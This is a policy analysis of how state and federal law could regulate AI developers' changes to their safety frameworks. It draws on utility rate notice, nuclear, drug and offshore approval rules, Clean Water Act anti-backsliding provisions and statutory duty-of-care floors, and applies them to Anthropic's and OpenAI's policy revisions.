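American electricity law has long combined advance notice of rate changes with a limited power to delay them. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act requires utilities to file their rates with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and keep them open to the public. A utility that wants to change a rate, or a rule affecting one, must give the commission and the public 60 days' notice by filing new schedules "stating plainly the change or changes to be made" and when they will take effect. In 1978, Congress doubled the notice period from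 30 days.

The change takes effect automatically unless the commission intervenes. The commission can open a hearing in response to a complaint or on its own initiative, and suspend the change for up to five months while it decides. It must give the utility written reasons for the suspension. If the commission has not decided when the suspension ends, the new rate applies anyway. If a developer had to follow the same timetable and announced a change on 1 March, the change could take effect on 30 April at the earliest, or on 30 September after a full suspension.

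Section 205 sets stricter rules for rate increases than for other changes. A utility seeking an increase must prove that the higher rate is just and reasonable. If the new rate takes effect before the hearing ends, the commission can order the utility to keep detailed accounts and later refund any unjustified part with interest. Under section 206, by contrast, the commission or a customer challenging a rate must prove that it is unreasonable.

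The act also contains a small precedent for publishing dissent. If the commissioners split two to two and the 60 days run out, the change counts as accepted, but each commissioner must add a written explanation of their views to the record. A similar rule for a developer's safety reviewers would leave the company's decision in place and let the public read the disagreement.

Part of the model does not transfer easily to AI. The commission can hold a useful hearing because the act requires rates to be "just and reasonable", whereas the state AI laws set no standard for how protective a framework must be. A state could still let the office in charge suspend a revision on narrower grounds, for example until the developer supplies a missing comparison of the texts or corrects a false claim. The office would then check the developer's explanation without having to decide whether the framework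 is safe enough.

A utility can refund its customers, but a developer cannot recall model weights that a thief has copied. A change to a framework should therefore take effect provisionally only if the company can quickly restore the old safeguard and doing so would undo most of the added danger. Changes to a filter on users' requests might qualify, but changes to a control that protects weights from theft would not.

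A long wait also affects what developers promise. In the earlier example, a promise of outside testing was worth $5 million to the developer, and each month's delay in withdrawing it had an expected cost of $2 million. A 60-day notice rule would bring that cost to $4 million, so the developer would still make the promise. If a regulator could suspend the change for five more months, each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a full suspension would add $1 million to the expected cost. The promise would no longer be worth making if that chance exceeded 10%. A suspension power would therefore work best if the regulator used it rarely and predictably.

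### Notice for every change or only for weakening changes

The main objection to a notice period is that a company may need to tighten its safeguards immediately. If a model attacks another company's systems, its developer should not have to wait 60 days to improve security. But a developer can usually do more than its framework requires without amending it. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring in August 2026, apparently without changing its Preparedness Framework. Even if a notice rule had covered every framework change, OpenAI could have introduced these measures immediately, and only its legal duty to maintain them would have started later.

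The objection is stronger when a safer practice conflicts with the existing text. Suppose a framework requires a company to send every new model to an outside laboratory for testing, and hackers break into the laboratory. The company needs to stop sending models that day, even though this means dropping a safeguard. A rule that covered only weakening changes could delay this change as much as a rule that covered all changes. Section 205 lets the commission waive the notice period for good cause, in an order that specifies the change and when it takes effect. An AI law would need a similar exception and an office that could grant it within hours.

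Requiring notice of every change also creates a problem for companies that revise often. Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy at intervals of 27, 27 and 43 days. To keep that schedule with a 60-day notice period, it would have had to propose each version before the previous one took effect, and readers would have had to follow several pending drafts at once.

Applying the rule only to changes that weaken a framework avoids most of these overlaps and lets improvements become binding immediately. But someone then has to decide which changes weaken it, and most of the larger revisions so far strengthened some commitments and weakened others. A developer could split such a revision, as Anthropic could have done by introducing Risk Reports in February 2026 and withdrawing the pause commitment two months later. A developer that classifies its own changes, however, has a reason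 to call a doubtful one an improvement and skip the notice.

Requiring notice of every change would make a good safeguard legally binding two months late, but the developer could use it in the meantime. Requiring notice only of weakening changes is riskier, because if a developer misclassifies one, the public loses a protection without warning. This is a reason to require notice by default and let a developer skip it only for changes that it certifies as purely stricter. If a certification is wrong, the law could keep the old text in force until the developer gives proper notice. A developer that wrongly removed a safeguard and released three models without it before giving notice would then have broken its framework three times, so developers would have a good reason to give notice whenever they were in doubt.

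## Requiring approval before a change takes effect

Under a prior approval rule, a change has no effect until a regulator or an accredited body accepts it. The reviewer can therefore block a weaker framework, which a notice period can only delay. The United States has such rules for nuclear plants and drug makers, and the United Kingdom has one for offshore oil and gas. Companies in all three industries can still make many changes without approval.

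### How prior approval works

Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside laboratory to test the developer's misuse filters before every release, and the developer wants to make the test optional. On 1 March, it files the new wording with a reviewer, along with its reasons and evidence. The reviewer checks whether the change needs approval and, if so, whether the developer has met the standard for approval.

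Meanwhile, the old text binds the developer. If it releases a model on 3 March without the test, it has violated its framework, whatever its executives have decided. If the reviewer accepts the change on 20 May, the test becomes optional that day. If the reviewer refuses, the developer can keep the test, propose something else or appeal. The old text applies until a new proposal or an appeal succeeds.

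In New York, companies can already ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. An AI law should let other people appeal too, because a developer will never challenge a decision in its own favour. When a nuclear plant's operator seeks a licence amendment, people whose interests it would affect can request a hearing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses US reactors. According to FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*, the NRC can let the amendment take effect before that hearing only if it finds that the change would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety.

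### Nuclear plants

Section 50.59 of the US nuclear regulations, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a plant's operator change its equipment and procedures without the NRC's approval, unless the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. In those cases, the operator needs a licence amendment first. Four of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could lead to a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover the design limits for the barriers around radioactive material and the methods the operator uses to show that the plant is safe.

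The criterion on methods would be useful for AI. It prevents an operator from making the plant look safer by choosing a more lenient calculation. The operator may alter an established calculation only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose.

When the operator makes a change without NRC approval, it must record why the change did not need approval. It must also report its changes to the NRC at least every 24 months. Inspectors can therefore check the operator's decision not to seek approval. SB 53 does not require a developer to record why it treated a change as immaterial.

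A different test applies to a plant's plan for radiological emergencies. The NRC project manager Alexander Adams explains the version adopted in 2011 in *Changes to 10 CFR 50.54(q) for Emergency Plans*. An operator may change its plan without NRC approval only if its analysis shows that the plan still meets the general requirements and that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. A change reduces effectiveness if it makes the operator less capable of performing an emergency function, such as warning the authorities. Adams's examples include slower responses and fewer staff on a shift. They also include edits that would stop the operator from declaring an emergency under conditions that used to require it, which closely resemble raising a capability threshold in an AI safety framework.

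The NRC uses both tests because its general requirements are broad. Some plants have addressed problems at their own sites by promising more than the minimum, and a test based only on the minimum would let them withdraw those promises. The effectiveness test would matter even more for AI, because the state laws list subjects that a framework must cover but set no minimum level of protection.

The approval rule applies only when the operator changes the plan's text. If a volunteer fire department that the plan relies on disbands, the rule does not apply, but the operator must still "follow and maintain the effectiveness" of the plan. A similar duty for AI developers would cover a company that dissolved the team responsible for its framework without changing the text.

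### Drugs and offshore platforms

A drug maker must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of every change to the conditions in a drug's approval. How long it must wait depends on the risk, under the rule reproduced in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*:

- **Major changes** have a substantial potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that may affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker needs approval before it distributes the changed product.
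- **Moderate changes** generally require a 30-day wait after the FDA receives the filing. During that time, the FDA can reply that the change is actually major or that information is missing, and the maker must then hold the product back.
- **Minor changes** go into the next annual report.

The FDA lets some safety improvements take effect as soon as it receives the filing. A company that learns of a new side effect can add or strengthen a warning at once if the evidence of a causal link is good enough. It generally needs approval before weakening a warning. Even a stronger warning needs approval first if it changes the summary of key information at the top of the label. The FDA uses these tiers because some manufacturing changes have a significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness and others have less, according to an FDA notice on govinfo.

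Drug makers can also get approval for a method of making future changes. They submit a protocol that specifies the tests they will run and the results that would show a certain type of change does no harm. Once the FDA approves the protocol, the agency may let them make changes of that type with a shorter wait or none.

The British offshore rules grew out of reforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people. Each installation has a safety case, a document explaining how its operator controls the risk of major accidents. Under Regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), revisions that make a material change "are not effective unless" the authority has accepted them. The operator must normally send the revised safety case, with the changes clearly marked, at least three months before it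 plans to make them, though the authority can shorten this period.

The Offshore Installations Regulations 2015 define the "current safety case" as the accepted document plus any revisions that the authority has accepted or that did not need acceptance. An AI law could define a developer's current framework in the same way. If executives adopted a weaker text without approval, the old safeguards would still bind the company. The definition would also end the dispute in California over which text binds a developer between adoption and publication.

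The British regulations give examples. Moving a production platform to a new location is always a material change, and drilling a well never is. OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* provides further advice from the industry. SB 53 also uses the word "material" but doesn't define it.

### Approval above a stated level of risk

| Subject | Changes the company may make alone | Changes that need approval first |
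|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment and procedures | Those that meet none of the eight criteria and leave the technical specifications alone | Those that more than minimally increase accident risk, create a new kind of accident or meet another criterion |
| Nuclear emergency plans | Those that keep the plan effective and compliant, with a report within 30 days | Those that reduce the operator's ability to perform an emergency function |
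| Drugs | Minor changes; moderate ones, usually after 30 days; many stronger warnings at once | Those with a substantial potential to harm the drug's quality, and most other label changes |
| Offshore safety cases | Immaterial revisions | Material changes |

In each industry, the company first decides whether a change needs prior approval, but the regulator can check that decision. Whether a change needs approval depends on its effect, not on how many words the company edits.

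All these regulators also start from a document they have already approved. No government approves a developer's first framework under the US state laws, so a reviewer might hold developers to a baseline that was weak from the start. A prior approval rule would also give developers a reason to write that first version as loosely as possible. A legislature could reduce this problem by having the reviewer assess every existing framework once before the rule on changes takes effect.

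Small changes can also add up. A developer could extend its deadline for answering a security alarm from 30 minutes to 35, then 40, then 45, and each step might look too small to need approval. Section 50.59 is vulnerable to this because an operator compares each new change with a safety report that already includes the operator's earlier changes. British operators must review the whole safety case at least every five years and send the authority a summary, as HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains. AI frameworks change much faster, so a better rule would be to compare each proposal with the last version the reviewer approved.

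### A test for AI frameworks

The "more than minimal" test for nuclear equipment would be hard to copy, because engineers can estimate how often a pump fails but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. The emergency-plan test is a better model, since it looks at what a company can do and not at the probability of an accident. An AI version might require approval for any change that would reduce a developer's ability to:

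- detect that a model has reached a dangerous capability
- protect model weights from theft, including by employees
- prevent misuse of a model that outsiders can use
- keep control of models that its own staff use
- hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready

The law would also need a standard for granting approval. The NRC decides on amendments to a nuclear licence using the considerations that apply to an initial licence, as far as they are relevant (eCFR, *Issuance of amendment*). The AI laws have no licensing standard to borrow. A workable substitute would be to approve a reduction only if the developer shows that another measure makes up for the lost protection, or that the old provision provided little protection.

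Under this test, a developer would need approval to raise a capability threshold, because it would then detect the danger later. It would also need approval to loosen a standard of proof or remove a risk category. It could replace an obsolete evaluation without approval if the new one was at least as likely to reveal the capability. Clear improvements would take effect immediately. Other changes that the developer considered harmless would wait 30 days, as moderate changes to drugs do, so that the reviewer could object to the classification.

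Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which excluded more insiders from the company's security standard, would have needed approval because it reduced one of the listed abilities. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, so it might have filed it as harmless. A reviewer would then have had 30 days to read the marked-up text and correct the filing.

Anthropic would then have had to support its published reasons with evidence. The reviewer could have asked how many employees could copy the weights, which controls would stop them, and whether the company could meet the old standard. The reviewer might have refused the change or approved it only if Anthropic added controls for those employees. With a three-month review, Anthropic would have had to file by 22 February 2025 to use the new standard for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

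Version 3.2, which strengthened the outside review of Risk Reports, would have taken effect without delay because it did not reduce any ability on the list. The reviewer could have confirmed this after the new protections were in force.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's pause commitment would have been a harder case. Under the proposed standard, the reviewer would probably have refused to approve it, because Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors does not show that the commitment was useless in every situation or that a Risk Report could replace it. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument would consider that refusal a mistake, so a legislature has to decide whether a reviewer may take competitors into account. Nuclear operators cannot justify a weaker emergency plan by pointing to a worse one at another plant, but unlike AI developers, they do not compete to build increasingly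 powerful systems.

### Who could review the changes

Among the states that have enacted framework laws, the most plausible reviewer is New York's Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act creates an office within the department to implement the act and charges large developers for the office's costs. From 2027, the office will receive confidential summaries of developers' assessments of internal-use risks, normally every three months. The department already does similar work when it decides whether health insurers may raise many of their premiums.

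Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad, but it probably doesn't include the power to require prior approval. The text from the New York State Senate lets the office write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but does not mention a power to reject them. A developer would argue that the legislature chose to require publication within 30 days of a change, and that an agency cannot require approval instead.

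New York precedent supports the developer. In 1987, the state's highest court struck down an agency's indoor smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office could, with less legal risk, require developers to send it every revision with the changes marked. It would need a new statute to require approval before those revisions take effect.

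The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over models but no power to approve framework updates. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, request mitigation measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office could use these powers to make a provider reverse a dangerous change, but only after the provider had confirmed the update. A revised Code of Practice could include a commitment to wait for approval, but companies could refuse to sign it.

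California's Attorney General is poorly suited to approving revisions, because the office sues companies for violating SB 53 and has no role in deciding what their frameworks contain. If it approved a revision, it might later have to sue a developer for conduct that the revision allowed. The legislature would do better to have a separate technical body approve revisions. The Department of Technology could propose this in the updates to the law that SB 53 requires it to recommend every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

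California could also use private reviewers. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, the application process and the procedures for suspending a designation.

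The act does not let these organisations approve or reject a change to a framework. It states that developers do not have to hire one, and that failing to meet a standard under the act does not by itself make anyone liable. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards. The signed act does not include the commission.

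SB 813 could still help a later approval law by producing a pool of reviewers whose expertise and independence the state has checked. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill the same day to create a registry of AI auditors. A future law could require a developer to obtain a report from a designated organisation before weakening its framework, and leave the final decision to a public agency.

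### Objections to prior approval

A reviewer would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them, and AI companies can pay such staff far more than governments can. But the number of reviews would be manageable. Anthropic and OpenAI published nine revisions to their main policies between October 2024 and July 2026, and seven of these, or about two a year for each company, weakened something or might have done so. At that rate, ten developers would produce about 20 cases a year. Developers could pay for the reviews, as they will pay for New York's office, and outside specialists could help with particular cases. A small team would still struggle with evidence from unreleased models unless the law gave it access to those models.

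Delay is a more serious problem because an obsolete safeguard can hold up a release without making anyone safer. Companies and governments can come to strongly resent slow approvals, as they have in the nuclear industry. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that its chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Officials estimated that it would save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would amend Part 50 of the regulations, which contains both rules on changes described above. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

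The savings estimate covers the whole overhaul, so it does not show how much approvals for changes cost. But an undated NRC draft, *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would let operators reduce an emergency plan's effectiveness without prior approval and require them to report changes within 30 days of making them. SB 53 already has a similar rule. The eCFR text of Part 53, the new reactor rules the NRC published in March 2026, still separates changes that need approval from those that do not.

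A slow review would also discourage specific promises. In the earlier example of a promise worth $5 million to the developer, a three-month review would raise the expected cost of withdrawing it to $6 million, so the developer would not make the promise. Approved protocols, an idea borrowed from drug regulation, could shorten the review. If the developer and the reviewer had already agreed how to recognise and replace an obsolete test, the review might take only a month, and the expected cost would fall back to $2 million. The law would also need deadlines for the reviewer and an emergency procedure for when a safeguard itself becomes dangerous.

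Even a fast and competent reviewer could give the public false confidence. A developer might advertise that the state had approved its framework, or use the approval as a defence after an accident. The reviewer should publish a narrow finding, for example that a new monitoring system protects users at least as well as the one it replaces. The law should prohibit companies from presenting this as a finding that a model is safe. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the act's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, but it does not settle the case. A similar rule for approvals would leave courts free to hold a developer responsible.

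Reviewers may also become too close to the companies they review. There are few frontier developers, so a private verifier could lose much of its income by upsetting one of them, and an official might hope to work for one later. SB 813 prohibits payments that depend on an assessment's result, but it lets the company under assessment pay the verifier at market rates. A verifier could therefore be formally independent and still worry about losing repeat business. The agency could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers to cases and collecting their fees from all developers. Publishing the reasons for each decision and letting outsiders appeal would make favouritism easier to challenge but would not rule it out.

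If private verifiers made the final decision, a developer could also challenge the law as an unconstitutional transfer of public power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 2025, the court upheld a telephone and internet subsidy programme in which a private company calculates figures for a federal agency, because the agency keeps the power to decide. State constitutions set different limits, but the safest choice under them would also be to have a verifier examine the evidence and make a recommendation, and a public official accept or reject the change.

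## Allowing only changes that strengthen a framework

A ratchet rule lets a developer strengthen its framework at any time but never weaken it. In its pure form, the rule needs no reviewer to weigh the developer's reasons, because no reason can justify weakening the framework. Someone still has to decide whether a new version is stronger, and many revisions are stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

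### Testing whether one version is stronger

A framework can be represented as a list of requirements, each with a level of strictness. A requirement that the developer deletes has a new level of zero, and one that it adds has an old level of zero. If the old levels are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and the new levels are b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, the new version is at least as strong only if bᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every requirement i. Strengthening some requirements therefore cannot make up for weakening another.

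Suppose a framework has four requirements, graded from 0 to 10, and the developer is considering two revisions. (The figures are invented.)

| Requirement | Current version | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of misuse filters | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Security of model weights | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Monitoring of internal use | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Public reporting | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total if all requirements count equally | 17 | 20 | 22 |
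| Total if security counts four times | 32 | 41 | 31 |

Revision A passes because it raises two requirements and lowers none. Revision B fails because it lowers security from 5 to 3, but it is not weaker than the current version either, since its monitoring and reporting are stricter. The test cannot rank Revision B against the current version, so a ratchet rule blocks the revision.

Ranking the versions by total score would require somebody to choose the weights. If all four requirements count equally, Revision B scores 22 and the current version scores 17. If security counts four times as much as each of the others, Revision B scores 31 and the current version scores 32. The order flips at a security weight of 3.5, because Revision B gives up two points of security for seven points elsewhere. Nobody knows how much each safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can show that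 the right weight is 3 and not 4. A scoring rule would also let a developer offset a lost safeguard by strengthening whichever requirement is cheapest to strengthen, which will often be reporting.

Revisions often strengthen some requirements and weaken others. If a revision changes four requirements, and each is independently as likely to be strengthened as weakened, the chance that none is weakened is 1 in 16. Anthropic and OpenAI have together made nine revisions since October 2024. A ratchet rule would clearly have allowed one, Anthropic's version 3.2, and blocked six. For versions 3.1 and 3.3, the answer depends on whether the reworded thresholds were stricter than the old ones.

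Even two versions of a single threshold can be impossible to rank by strictness, because each may cover a model that the other misses. A new version is at least as strict as the old one only if it covers every model that the old one covered. In the earlier example of a company held back by a chip shortage, version 3.1 of Anthropic's AI research threshold covered a model that version 3.0 missed. Suppose instead that the company would progress by 12 points a year without AI and progresses by 21 with it. Version 3.0 covers this model because it requires only 20 points a year. The acceleration test in version 3.1 does not, because it requires twice 12, or 24.

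### Applying the test to Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy fails the test because it dropped the pause commitment. It also added reporting duties, so neither the old version nor the new one counts as stronger under the test. If Anthropic had designated the policy as its legal framework, a rule allowing only strengthening changes would have blocked the revision. Anthropic could still have added the reporting duties while keeping the pause commitment.

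A rule that allows only strengthening changes might not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment in practice. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it but used the exception in its footnote about less careful competitors, or dropped it openly. They preferred open withdrawal, partly because relying on the footnote would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. The rule would have prevented the withdrawal but not the use of the footnote, since using an existing exception does not change the framework.

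The rule would have worked better if it had applied from the beginning. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this into the exception for less careful competitors. Widening an exception weakens every requirement it covers, so the rule would have blocked this change if it had been in force since 2023.

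### The Clean Water Act's ratchet

A factory or sewage plant in the United States needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit limits how much of each pollutant it may release. Since 1987, section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, in govinfo's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, has restricted "backsliding", which means replacing one of these limits with a looser one.

The section covers two situations. In the first, no national standard exists for an industry, so a permit official sets a limit for each plant using professional judgement. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later publishes a looser national standard, the official may not relax the plant's limit to match it. In the second, officials have derived a limit from state standards, such as those for water quality, and the section restricts relaxing it. Separate regulations cover most other permit conditions,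 including monitoring requirements, according to EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010).

Officials compare each new limit with the old limit for the same pollutant, so they do not need a total score. The comparison is usually easy because the limits are numbers. A limit of 75 milligrams per litre, for example, is looser than a limit of 60. A few requirements in an AI framework are also numerical, such as the deadline for answering a security alarm, but most describe a practice, such as controlling employees' access to model weights.

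The act also has exceptions, and a public authority decides whether they apply. In *Texas Mun. Power Agency v. Administrator*, reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, a permit holder had asked the EPA to delete conditions from its permit, citing technical or legal mistakes. The court held that a modification lets the EPA correct routine errors but is not a way for dischargers "freely to relax" their limits. An AI ratchet with exceptions would need a similar authority, so it would no longer work without a reviewer.

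The exceptions can allow substantial changes. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a federal appeals court upheld a 2017 permit that dropped earlier limits on the concentration of pollutants and raised the limit on the total mass of nitrogen. The court found that the EPA, which had relied on a 2016 New Mexico report about how much pollution the water could take, had applied an exception properly.

No exception permits a limit that would violate the national standards in force or the water-quality standards. In an example from the EPA manual, a plant has a limit of 60 milligrams per litre for suspended solids but discharges 100, and its operator wants the limit raised to 100. New modelling shows that the river would meet its quality standard at 75, so the official may raise the limit to 75 but not to 100.

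### Exceptions that would suit AI frameworks

The act has five main exceptions, apart from variances that the EPA grants under other sections. The table shows how each might apply to an AI framework.

| Clean Water Act exception | Possible case in AI | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has changed substantially | A developer withdraws a model from public use and no longer needs filters for public users | Yes, if the danger has gone |
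| New information would have justified a looser limit from the start | Experiments show that a required test does not measure the dangerous capability | Yes, with outside confirmation |
| The official made a technical or legal mistake | A threshold covers models that its authors plainly did not mean to cover | Yes, but narrowly |
| An event outside the plant's control leaves no reasonable remedy | Hackers break into the laboratory that tests the developer's models | Yes, temporarily |
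| The plant properly ran the required equipment but still missed the limit | A developer builds the promised security, but an independent team breaks through it | Rarely |

The most useful exception is for new information, which Congress limited to information that was unavailable when the official issued the permit. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count. The EPA manual describes a sewage plant that has been violating its limit for faecal bacteria and asks for a looser one after the state relaxes its standard. The plant cannot have the looser limit, because a revised regulation is not new information and the river still fails its quality standards.

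An AI law could similarly exclude weaker industry practice from what counts as new information. Anthropic learned after 2023 that governments and competitors had not responded to its policy as it had hoped. This was new, but it concerned other organisations' behaviour, not whether a pause would prevent harm from Anthropic's own models. The exception for outside events needs the same limit. Otherwise, a developer could weaken its framework by citing a rival's reckless release as an event beyond its control, just as a competitor clause would allow.

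Excluding new test methods would be too strict for AI, where a test can become obsolete within months. But without that exclusion, a developer could write an easier test and cite the better results as a reason to drop a safeguard. A compromise could follow another example in the EPA manual, in which a permit limits the overall toxicity of a plant's discharge and the plant discovers that one pollutant is responsible. The official may be able to replace the general limit with one for that pollutant if the plant shows that the water will still meet its standards. The manual suggests that the official consider continuing to monitor overall toxicity, in case there are other causes. A developer that replaces a broad evaluation with a narrower one could likewise be required to keep running the old evaluation for a year and report the results.

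The exception for mistakes might have covered Anthropic's July 2026 change to its AI research threshold. Under the April wording, a model could cross the threshold while progress was steady, even though Anthropic wanted the threshold to identify acceleration. A reviewer could reasonably call this a drafting mistake. The pause commitment is different because Anthropic had repeated it in several versions and described it as central to the policy.

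The exception for equipment that fails is the most dangerous one to copy, because a developer that cannot secure a model should generally hold it back. But the exception rightly requires the plant to install the equipment before asking for relief. Under the same condition, a company that wanted to exclude some employees from its security standard, as Anthropic did in May 2025, would first have to build the controls and show that the controls could not meet the old standard.

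### Objections to a ratchet

Developers wrote their first thresholds with little evidence, and some will prove wrong. If developers can only strengthen a framework, they can correct thresholds that are too lax but not those that are too strict, so the mistakes accumulate in one direction. Suppose the right level for a requirement is 5, where higher is stricter, and each new version is based on an estimate of 4 or 6, with equal probability. A developer that can revise in both directions will average 5. One that can only raise the requirement will stay at 6 after the first estimate of 6, which has a 15 in 16 chance of occurring within four versions.

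A legislature might accept some unnecessary safeguards, since they usually cost money while a missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe. But unnecessary ones can also make people less safe by taking staff away from useful work. Williams and Freund do not expect today's frameworks to remain suitable as AI becomes more capable, and they warn the industry against settling on one approach too early. The exceptions for mistakes and new information would let a developer correct some errors, but only if it could prove them.

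A law could help developers replace obsolete tests by letting the choice of test expire after two years while keeping the duty to test for the capability. The developer would then have to choose a suitable test again, but would not have to prove that the old one had been a mistake. The law would need to set a minimum period, because a developer could otherwise make every test expire after a month. Core duties, such as protecting model weights, should not expire. The Clean Water Act treats pollution limits this way, since its ban on backsliding applies when an official renews a permit.

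A strict ratchet could also block a revision that would make people safer overall. Revision B might be such a revision if the developer's models were more likely to escape its control than to be stolen. An item-by-item ratchet would handle this case better than a rule that accepts or rejects the whole document, because it would put the stricter monitoring and reporting into force while keeping security at 5. The resulting levels of 6, 5, 7 and 6 would be at least as strong as both the current version and Revision B on every requirement.

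But the developer may not be able to afford that combination. If it planned to move its security engineers to monitoring, it would have to hire more people or abandon the improvement. So the law might apply the ratchet only to a few core requirements and let developers weaken one of the rest to strengthen another. It could also let a reviewer approve such a trade between core requirements in unusual cases.

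A ratchet gives developers an even stronger reason than a slow approval process does to promise less, because they can never withdraw a bad promise. Companies face the same problem under the Clean Water Act. The law-journal article *Antibacksliding* compares a discharge permit to a contract and warns permit holders to examine the limits carefully before agreeing to them. A trial period would reduce this problem. Under EPA guidance, the ban on backsliding does not apply to a new limit while a challenge has suspended it, so officials can still loosen the limit before it takes effect. An AI law could go further and let developers withdraw a new requirement during its first six months, before the ratchet applies.

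### Statutory floors

A legislature can instead write a minimum duty into the law. This duty applies whatever the developer's framework contains, so the developer cannot remove it by revising the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, set a minimum standard by banning developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. Developers also had to implement appropriate safeguards against that risk. The ban covered most internal use as well as public release, because the act defined "deploy" to include using a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The Attorney General could have sought a court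 order requiring a developer to stop, and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

The 2026 amendment removed the ban, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) newly required developers to justify material modifications, which the original act had only required them to publish. Developers must therefore justify materially weakening a framework, but New York law no longer limits how weak their safeguards can become.

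The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have required each developer to have a safety protocol that satisfied its duty "to take reasonable care" not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have revised its protocol, but a version too weak to satisfy the duty would have broken the law. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, which would have made it harder to replace a precise promise with a vague one. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that the protocol was not enough to prevent critical harm.

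Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". This standard is relative to the best available knowledge and practice, so it should rise as safety research improves. But the best available safeguards may still be inadequate for a very dangerous model. A ban on unreasonable risk could prohibit its release even if no developer knew how to make it safer.

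### How a floor limits revisions

Suppose the law in the four-item example requires at least level 3 for outside tests, security and monitoring, and at least level 2 for reporting. Revision B would then be lawful, because it lowers security only to 3. Cutting security to 1 would violate the law, however much the developer improved its reporting. The developer can't lower any requirement below the floor, but it can replace an obsolete test or correct an overly strict threshold without proving that an exception applies.

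Real floors use words such as "reasonable" instead of numbers. What counts as reasonable depends on what people know about the danger and the available safeguards, so the duty can become stricter without an amendment. This partly answers Newsom's concern that regulation must keep pace with the technology. Ambitious promises also carry no penalty under a floor, because a company that promises security at level 9 has the same minimum duty as one that promises level 3.

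The opening example of the two-person rule for model weights would also have had a different result under New York's original act. The developer could have deleted the rule and released the model if another control protected the weights just as well, but the release would have broken the law if the remaining security left an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The same flexibility makes a floor hard to enforce before a disaster. A state can easily prove that a developer skipped a promised laboratory test, but it would need experts to prove that a new model's risk was unreasonable, and other experts would disagree. A floor also allows a company to remove most of the protection it promised, for example by reducing its security from 9 to 3, as long as it still meets the minimum.

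Competitors could also weaken a floor. If every developer dropped a safeguard, a company might argue that a reasonable developer no longer needed it. American courts do not have to accept that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking working radios, even though most owners did not supply them. A legislature could state explicitly that common practice does not excuse an unreasonable risk.

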